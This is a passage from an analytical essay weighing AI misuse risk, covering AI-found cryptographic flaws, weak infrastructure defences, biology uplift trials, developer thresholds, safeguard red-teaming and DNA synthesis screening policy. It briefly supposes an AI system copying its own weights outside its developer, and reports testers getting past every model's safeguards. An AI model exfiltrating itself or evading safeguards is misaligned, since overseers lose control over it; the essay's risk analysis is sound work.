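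Earlier the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematical case for two of the main post-quantum replacements, the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the company said the method breaks neither in practice but that it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how researchers using Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected a system in use.

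The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes on the July results, thought AI could hardly have become good at this work at a better time. The world is already changing its public-key methods, so it can discard weak candidates before everyone depends on them. He allowed for one exception, which is that AI might undermine all the hard problems at once.

The discovery matters to the extinction argument because it shows that AI can now find flaws in systems that experts have studied for decades. An attacker who could exploit the weaknesses might read secrets or impersonate someone. Some of this damage is already beyond repair, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later, and new encryption protects only messages sent after people adopt it. None of this kills anyone directly, although stolen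 secrets could help with an attack that does.

### How well systems are defended

The switch to post-quantum cryptography is one part of the defence with public targets and progress figures. Whitehouse said this cryptography already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Martin reports that the NCSC still wants the highest-priority systems switched by the end of 2030, and that Whitehouse insisted the date was not optional. In the US, an executive order in 2026 brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Google is aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years switching their own systems, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

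The 70% figure probably overstates how well systems are defended, because well-maintained websites, browsers and phones carry most internet traffic and update themselves automatically. A controller in a pumping station sends very little traffic, and its owner may have no way to update it. In its advisory of 2 December, the NSA tells operators to decide what to do about equipment they can't patch. Otto quotes the chief security officer of Keyfactor, which sells encryption management, as expecting critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff to struggle most.

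Official audits have also found weaknesses in government IT and drinking-water systems. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that independent assessors had found significant gaps in the cyber defences of 58 critical government IT systems. Departments were also running at least 228 outdated systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were. In the US, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency examined 1,062 drinking-water systems in 2024 and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97 of them, which serve about 27 million people.

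Organisations are slow to fix flaws even when a patch exists. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that they had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, which attackers can reach from the internet. The median fix took 32 days. This delay mattered less when few people could turn a published flaw into a working attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against a whole network took less than six hours.

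AI can also make the backlog worse for a while. The 21 organisations in Epoch's count had about 3.6 times as many serious flaws recorded in May as in an average month of 2025, a 262% increase. If a customer could repair only as many flaws each month as it did in 2025, each month at the new rate would add about 2.6 times as many flaws to its backlog as it could repair in a month. Security improves in the long run when good researchers report flaws, but attackers can read the announcements too and exploit the flaws before customers repair them.

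In November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and that years of "tech on the cheap" have left organisations exposed. In June, a joint statement from the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had put the threat months away, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) names hospitals and water treatment plants among the expected targets. Many of the signatories gain from alarm because they sell security products or AI models, but the intelligence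 agencies sell neither and reached a similar view.

So the second premise, that cyber defences are weak, also has good support. Some systems are much more weakly defended than others, and the weakest include some that people need to stay alive.

### Whether the advantage stays with attackers

How much these weaknesses add to the risk over a decade depends on how long they last. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, calls the present "a horrible temporary period for cybersecurity". He blames fast competition between AI companies and slow progress in strengthening the world's software, but thinks people can solve these problems. He also thinks defenders need open-weight models to strengthen software. A reader replied that nothing shows the period to be temporary. Software changes constantly, so defenders have to keep every vulnerability patched, while an attacker needs only one that works. The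 law firm Stephenson Harwood makes the same argument in *That Mythos moment*, and adds that AI appears to worsen an existing imbalance.

The reader's argument is persuasive because even excellent maintenance can leave an attacker a way in. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 flaws that an attacker could use, and a 99.9% chance of repairing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

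Getting in is only the beginning of most attacks, though. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and a real intruder who takes that many has to avoid detection at every one, so it is now the defender who needs to succeed only once. As an invented example, if the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each step, and the chances are independent, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 19% of the time. If they have a 10% chance, it is about 3%. A fast attacker may still finish before anyone reacts to the alarm. But the institute's published tests provide little evidence about this stage of an attack, because nobody in them was trying to catch the model.

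Defenders also have an advantage because they own the systems. They can search their code at their own pace and with full access, and one repair to shared software can protect millions of users. The AI Security Institute tried several frontier models on its own systems, and every model found weaknesses worth patching. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the companies' August letter, which describes a "defenders' window" in which AI can help repair flaws that have built up for years.

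The curl result gives Lambert some support. After years of heavy checking, a very strong model found almost nothing left to repair, so a given model may eventually find few flaws left in well-maintained software. A stronger model might find more, and the weaknesses in cryptography show that experts can miss flaws even after decades of checking. If so, each new model would start another round of searching, and the outcome would depend on whether defenders got the model first and installed the repairs in time.

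Both of them are probably right about different systems. The bad period could well be short for browsers, phones and large cloud services, whose makers can repair them automatically. For old hospital machines and water plants that nobody can patch, it will last until someone replaces the equipment, which could take decades. The old equipment therefore matters most to the extinction argument.

### How many people cyberattacks kill

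Cyberattacks on infrastructure have killed few people so far. In December 2015, attackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Operators restored power within about six hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware spread through hospitals in England and forced them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. A later study of hospital records found no increase in deaths.

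Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, has caused worse harm. After criminals attacked a London blood-testing provider in June 2024, one of the affected hospital trusts concluded that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. University of Minnesota economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mostly covers people over 65, so the total across all patients was presumably higher. If the worldwide toll were a hundred times their upper figure, it would be 6,700 deaths over six years, or fewer than one in a million people now alive.

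Past cyberattacks are weaker evidence about future harm than they seem. Criminals who want a ransom have no reason to kill their victims, and governments that can attack a power grid have mostly held back for fear of retaliation. None of these attackers had a frontier model. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible, and could attack many hospitals and power companies at once, might do far more damage than any attack so far.

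There is still reason to expect a limit on how many people a cyberattack could kill. Malware kills only indirectly, by stopping something people need or making a machine do something dangerous, and the effect depends on how long the failure lasts and how people respond. A months-long power failure across a whole continent could kill a very large number of people, because water, food and medicine depend on electricity. But roughly 700 million people have no electricity at home, and many of them grow much of their own food. An attack on the power grid would not directly affect them, though they would suffer if world trade collapsed. The record on deaths supports Noah Smith's view that cyberattacks are trivial compared with a pandemic.

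Forecasts of cyber "catastrophe" can count financial losses as well as deaths. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts and defined a catastrophe as either a financial loss of more than $100 billion or more than 1 million deaths. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost about $10 billion by the White House's estimate, so an attack ten times as expensive could reach the threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm and may have imagined different routes to the same threshold. They also put weapons and cyberattacks in a single category, for which the experts estimated a chance of catastrophe above 10% even if governments and companies took practical precautions. That figure doesn't separate the risk of cyberattacks from the risk of biological or other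 weapons.

### Cyberattack as a means to something else

If cyberattacks alone are unlikely to kill everyone, they matter to the extinction argument mainly because they could make another threat worse, for example through the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters). Anthropic's limited release of Mythos and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra work only while the companies control the weights. A thief with a full copy could run the model without the company's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. The institute tested Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so its results better reflect the capabilities a thief would have than those an ordinary customer has.

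Stealing a model would matter most if the model were also dangerous in biology, because the thief could then use it to develop a weapon that spreads from person to person. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models. In the loss-of-control version of the argument, the AI system itself could copy its weights to computers outside the company.

An attacker could also use a cyberattack to disable the response to another disaster. During an epidemic, health authorities need working laboratories, hospital records, factories and communications. If they lost these for a few weeks, the disease could spread much further before anyone organised an effective response. A cyberattack could also contribute to a nuclear war, for example by causing a false alarm.

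An example with invented numbers shows how much this could add to the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance over ten years of a biological attack that aims to kill everyone. Suppose the attack would have a 1% chance of succeeding if the response works normally, and a 3% chance if a cyberattack has disabled the response. If the attacker has a 25% chance of disabling it, the total risk of extinction is 0.2 × (0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.03), or 0.3%. Without the risk of a cyberattack it would be 0.2%, so the risk of a cyberattack adds 0.1 percentage points.

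Even if the attacker were certain to disable the response, better hacking would raise this figure only to 0.6% (0.2 × 0.03). To reach 10% with the same chance of an attempt, the disease would need a 50% chance, rather than 3%, of killing everyone once the response had failed.

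## Biology: how much frontier models would help an attacker

A cyberattack adds little to the risk of extinction unless someone also has a disease that could kill almost everyone. So the misuse version of the argument depends mostly on biology, particularly on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available help (in most studies, the internet).

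People use the word "uplift" for very different measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it doesn't specify how a study works, what quantity is estimated or the direction of the effect. A "fourfold uplift" could mean that people answered four times as many questions correctly or, far more alarmingly, that four times as many of them succeeded in a laboratory.

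The public evidence comes from question-and-answer tests, red-teaming (in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities) and controlled trials that compare people with and without access to a model. Question-and-answer tests measure what a model knows. Red-teaming can cover a whole project, from the first idea to the logistics, but depends on the judgement of a few experts. Only a trial measures how much difference a model makes to the people using it, and only a laboratory trial can show whether they succeed at the physical work.

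### What the models know

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. Expert virologists get about 22% of the questions right. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties (METR, 2026).

Newer models score higher. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, up from 48% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests). In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that Beam scored 52%, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro and below two other models. DeepSeek is a Chinese company known for open-weight models, so high scores are not limited to models whose developers can see what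 users ask.

The same report covers a newer test about human pathogens, on which all 13 models beat the experts' 31%, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. The top five models were within one percentage point of each other. The AI Security Institute found a similar gap on its own set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at advising on failed experiments.

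The best models now outscore specialists on written questions. But they still get more than 40% of the Virology Capabilities Test wrong, and a novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong. The scores are also becoming less useful for comparing models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information about what a new model can do. The recent gains were mostly on the hardest tasks, which researchers expect to matter most for real risks.

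OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that existing benchmarks rely on charts and images that scientists selected for their papers, and may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations common in ordinary lab work. OpenAI has built a test of 100 routine tasks to cover some of what they miss.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, held in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and were trained only in safety and in using AI.

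The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured the models' abilities rather than their safeguards. The main measure, set in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the group with models did so, compared with five in the internet-only group.

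Studies done on computers have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. The AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write plans for a virology experiment, and graded whether the plans were feasible. The table gives the main results. A ratio of 1 would mean the models made no difference.

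| Study | Task | Ratio, with a model to without | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task, estimated from all five | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Accuracy on questions and computer tasks | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
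| AI Security Institute | Odds of writing a feasible plan | 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |

The main laboratory trial found no statistically significant effect, but its estimate is imprecise, so it is better evidence against a huge effect than against a modest one. So few people succeeded in either group that the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. Even if ten people with models had completed the core tasks, twice as many as did so without them, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

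Most of the other measurements slightly favour the group with models. Hong and colleagues estimate a probability of about 86% that models have a positive effect on a typical task, but they added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose beforehand. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% compared with 63%. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner and got further through nearly every intermediate step of the other tasks.

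Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while participants without models grew more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The large ratios from the computer studies also need careful interpretation. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that the fourfold gain in accuracy took novices from about 5% to about 17%, which is still poor. But the questions were very hard, and novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. In many cases the models did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices missed some of the help the models could have given.

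The 4.7 in the last row is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If 10% of people without a model wrote a feasible plan, for example, about 34% of people with a model did, which is a large gain in planning. The AI Security Institute had scientists test some AI-written plans in a laboratory, and the plans worked, but this doesn't show that the people who wrote plans with a model's help could have carried them out. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two novice trials that uplift may be much greater for analysis on a computer than for laboratory work.

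### Whether hands-on skill is the barrier

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking the US Congress to make synthesis screening, the checking of orders for synthetic DNA, mandatory. In a letter quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they described "a real possibility" that, because of AI, the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from biological weapons "will meaningfully erode".

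Others think written knowledge was never the main obstacle. Scientists depend on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. They also need equipment, and enough time and money to fail repeatedly. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure neither hands-on skill nor the ability to keep a project going for weeks.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that designs biology tests for AI, thinks critics overstate this barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes routine bench skills, which people learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, such as diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented, which takes years. Basic competence is common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering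 biological systems. Jia et al. accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but say the simplest kinds of misuse don't need it.

Their argument is convincing about basic skills, but the simplest kind of misuse may not be enough to start a pandemic, let alone cause extinction. An attacker who tries to build a more ambitious weapon is more likely to run into problems that no manual covers.

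In the DNA assembly task of the 2025 trial, 60 participants with models got as far as requesting materials, but only 12 of them completed the task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study of the trial's laboratory notebooks by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reports that 31 of the 60 had made a wrong choice that they could have avoided entirely on a computer. Only the other 29 had a workable plan by their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The trial had at first seemed to favour the sceptics because 56 of the 60 appeared to have requested the right materials, which suggested that those who failed lacked laboratory skill rather than knowledge.

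So the models' bad advice explains part of the null result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a repeat of the trial to show more uplift. As a rough estimate, if all 60 had started from a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have completed the task instead of 12. This probably overstates how much the newer models would help, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at lab work.

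The reanalysis weakens the sceptics' case, but it is still a good one. More than half of the people with a workable plan failed, even though they were attempting only one task in a longer sequence and worked in a laboratory that someone else had paid for and stocked. An attacker would also have to find the equipment and keep the work secret. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, could get help from other people, and might not be a novice. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

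Five of the 76 people in the control group completed the core tasks using only the internet, which is also worrying because it suggests that inexperience is not a complete barrier even without AI. Completing a training version of the work is far from making a weapon, but Benthall asks how much of the danger to blame on AI, and these five successes are evidence against blaming AI for all of it.

Uplift would also have to be very large to raise the chance of extinction to 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI the chance of a human-made disease killing everyone within ten years is 0.1%. If models made each attempt 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance would be about 0.14%. A fivefold uplift would make it 0.5%, and reaching 10% would take a hundredfold uplift. Someone who starts from 2% needs only a fivefold uplift, but has to justify the 2%. AI could also raise the number of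 attempts, which a trial with volunteers can't measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Help for trained scientists

Novices have the most to learn from a model, but they may not gain the most dangerous abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level training may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts in the relevant field already have the basic skills, so they mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

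The public evidence on how much models help experts comes mainly from developers' own tests, which involve planning and analysis more than laboratory work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists planned a difficult piece of virology on paper. Those who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, according to *Section 2*, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 despite being the stronger model overall, which suggests that much of the difference between these results is due to chance. Nobody produced a plan free of critical errors. In a second trial, on catastrophic scenarios, the graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed.

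Red-teaming of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 gave mixed results. Anthropic reports that its experts found the model very strong at surveying the literature and at high-level planning. The biologists gave it a median uplift score of 2, which on Anthropic's scale means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model no better. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. The panels were so small that one expert's opinion can change the overall result.

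To test Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on hard research problems with no direct link to weapons. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In the virus scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said that they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to produce without it. The equivalent estimate for reports produced with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

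But the reports were not very good. No team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was wrong about how new its ideas were and which technical details mattered. A model that cuts three weeks of work to two days is a serious research tool even if the work is mediocre, but reaching an unworkable plan sooner is of limited use to someone trying to build a weapon. An expert who can spot the mistakes is a bigger danger, because they can discard the bad ideas and still save time.

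No comparable trial has tested experts in a laboratory. GovAI's article argues that researchers should begin piloting such trials now, because those for some of the most serious threats will be much harder to design and run than the trial with novices. The lack of evidence matters for the extinction argument because building a weapon that could kill everyone would presumably take more skill than building a less lethal one.

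### What the developers say about their thresholds

Each of the main developers has set thresholds for dangerous biological ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent became the first product that OpenAI rated "high" for biological risk. A model at this level can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said at the time that it was applying the rating as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the product could do this.

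Anthropic's first threshold, CB-1, is similar. It covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached this threshold, but "conservatively" treats its recent frontier models as if they have. It applies filters, access controls and protection against the theft of model weights, and thinks these make the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". The filters were off for the contractors' chats, so they gave no protection there.

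Google's threshold is for models that would significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. In August 2025, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level set below this threshold. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold itself.

These statements are easy to exaggerate. A company that adds safeguards as a precaution because it can't rule out a dangerous ability hasn't shown whether the model has it. The laboratory trial with novices is too imprecise to settle the question.

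Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, is more relevant to extinction because it concerns new weapons, and no known disease has come close to killing everyone. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. A well-resourced team with such a model could complete a project that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

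Anthropic has come close to saying that a model has crossed this line. In June 2026, it concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, saying it had few good new ideas and poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives much the same reasons. The company reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November.

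Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it. The scores rise a little with each model while the decision stays the same, so he doubts that this method would catch the important step in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for new weapons, so the company may not have judged every model against exactly the same standard. The decisions matter less in practice than they might, because Anthropic restricts access to the models' most sensitive biology abilities anyway.

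The weaknesses that Anthropic describes match what the graders found in the 16-hour exercises. This is some reason to trust its account, even though a dishonest company would want to deny that its product had crossed such a line. AI companies are working hard to remove these weaknesses for ordinary scientific reasons, since a drug company wants a model with original ideas and good judgement just as much as an attacker does. The fact that current models fall short of CB-2 is therefore weak evidence about models five years from now.

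### Specialised design models

Besides chatbots, researchers have built design models, which learn from biological data such as DNA sequences and propose new sequences. Users must be able to state a biological problem precisely and test the output, so these models are mostly useful to experts.

In the best-known result so far, researchers at the Arc Institute used Evo 2, a model trained on roughly 9 trillion DNA base pairs, to design complete genomes for harmless viruses that infect only bacteria (Igiogbe, 2026, *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*). They built the most promising designs, and some produced working viruses. These were the first viable virus genomes of this kind designed by an AI. Igiogbe says that designing a working genome is different from understanding why it works.

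That difference limits what the result implies about weapons. The team started from one of the most thoroughly studied viruses and could test its designs quickly and safely on bacteria. Someone designing a new human disease would have no quick or safe way to find out how it would spread between people or how many it would kill. Still, the result is the first to show that AI can design a complete working virus. Wong and Tee (2026) say in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* that scientists have crossed an important line, and ask whether safeguards are developing fast enough.

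General models are also starting to do this work. *Section 2* reports that Mythos Preview's average score on a task of predicting and designing RNA sequences was higher than those of three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists in machine learning for biology (57 people, according to Anthropic's later system card). General models can also operate specialised tools for their users, so using those tools may come to require less skill. The designs would still have to work outside the computer, and there is much less evidence on that step.

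## How well biosecurity would prevent or contain an attack

An attacker still has to obtain materials and release a pathogen that health authorities fail to contain, however good a model's advice is. Safeguards in the models and checks on DNA orders can stop an attack before it starts. Disease surveillance, vaccines, protective equipment and clean indoor air limit how far the pathogen spreads.

The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security help produce, covers most of these defences. Its 2021 edition gave 195 countries an average score of 38.9 out of 100, with the lowest scores in prevention. But the index poorly predicts how a country will do in a real pandemic. The United States ranked first in the 2019 edition, then had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

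### Safeguards in the models

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous biological requests, and the largest companies also filter users' requests and the models' answers. The companies mostly decide for themselves how strict these filters are. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law sets a standard that a biological filter must meet.

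The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had found a way past these safeguards in every system they tested. However, the time they needed to do this for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Most people who might want to misuse a model have much less skill than the institute's testers, and a company can notice repeated attempts and close the account, but seven hours is not long for someone planning a mass murder.

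The safeguards work only where a company applies them, and Anthropic failed to apply them to its contractors' chats. Users of an open-weight model can also remove them. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that even if the leading developer made its model impossible to misuse, at least one competitor would probably fail to. This layer of defense is therefore only as strong as the safeguards on the least protected model that is good enough to help an attacker.

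### Synthesis screening

Many laboratories order custom DNA online from companies that synthesize it. In synthesis screening, the company checks whether the order contains sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, and whether the customer is legitimate. The check doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used, if any, so it can also stop someone using an open-weight model.

Gene synthesis companies started screening orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus, and describes American practice since then as a series of reactions by government and industry. In 2009 a group of producers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop common safeguards. Many of the largest producers now screen their orders,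 but no general US law requires them to.

The US government has used its research money to encourage screening. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by the health department's office for emergency preparedness, made screened purchases a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. In May 2025, a presidential order told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, which was 15 months after the deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

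The new policy is much stricter. Laboratories with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, which must use screening tools that the standards agency NIST has verified. Suppliers must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the suppliers, whereas the old framework mostly relied on their own assurances. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

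The policy also covers new benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They must block any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. All these rules take effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027.

The policy exempts privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with both exempt and covered customers may well screen everyone, but NTI points out that one with only exempt customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

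王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports three scientists' reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA, which the journal *Science* collected. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was more worried that the policy applies only in the United States and that it encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines.

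Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, has set targets for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If these targets were met and the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, an order from a randomly chosen supplier would face an effective check about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Someone who knew which suppliers don't screen could avoid the check, so Sentinel Bio also wants that information to stay hard to find.

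They concede that many current screening protocols may be inadequate without further updates. They are optimistic about the updates, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it proved less robust than they hope.

Britain, the EU and New Zealand are also working on nucleic acid synthesis screening, according to Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a company that sells only in its own country would have no such incentive.

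### The open letter and the bills in Congress

In the June 2026 letter, the AI companies' leaders and their co-signatories asked Congress to make screening mandatory for all suppliers. They also want suppliers to keep records of what they make, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening, and they expect this to deter some people from attempting an attack. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Meta's chief AI officer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, reproduces it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

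The letter's claims about AI are more cautious than much of the news coverage of the letter. The signatories call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and write that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Nathan Lambert, who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, signed it. So the letter is good evidence that experts consider screening worthwhile, but very weak evidence that they expect a catastrophe, let alone extinction.

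The AI companies are asking Congress to regulate an industry other than their own, but the heads of two makers of synthetic DNA, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed the request. Producers that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to want it made compulsory, since they compete with companies that skip it.

The main bill is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the customer. The department would have to audit suppliers and test them at random intervals. Courts could fine individuals who broke the rules up to $500,000 and companies up to $750,000.

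The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and notes that many leading American companies already meet its standards. NSCEB (2026), the congressional commission on biotechnology, reports that Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have also endorsed it. But in June Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described the bill as moving slowly, and it was still pending in November. The table compares it with the other American measures.

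| Measure | Main effect | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House screening policy | Binds laboratories with federal life-science funding | Issued; in full force from October 2027 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Would bind all suppliers to the US market | Pending in the Senate |
| H.R. 10197 | Would tighten the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | Pending in the House |
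| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | Would fund research on voluntary standards | Passed the House; pending in the Senate |

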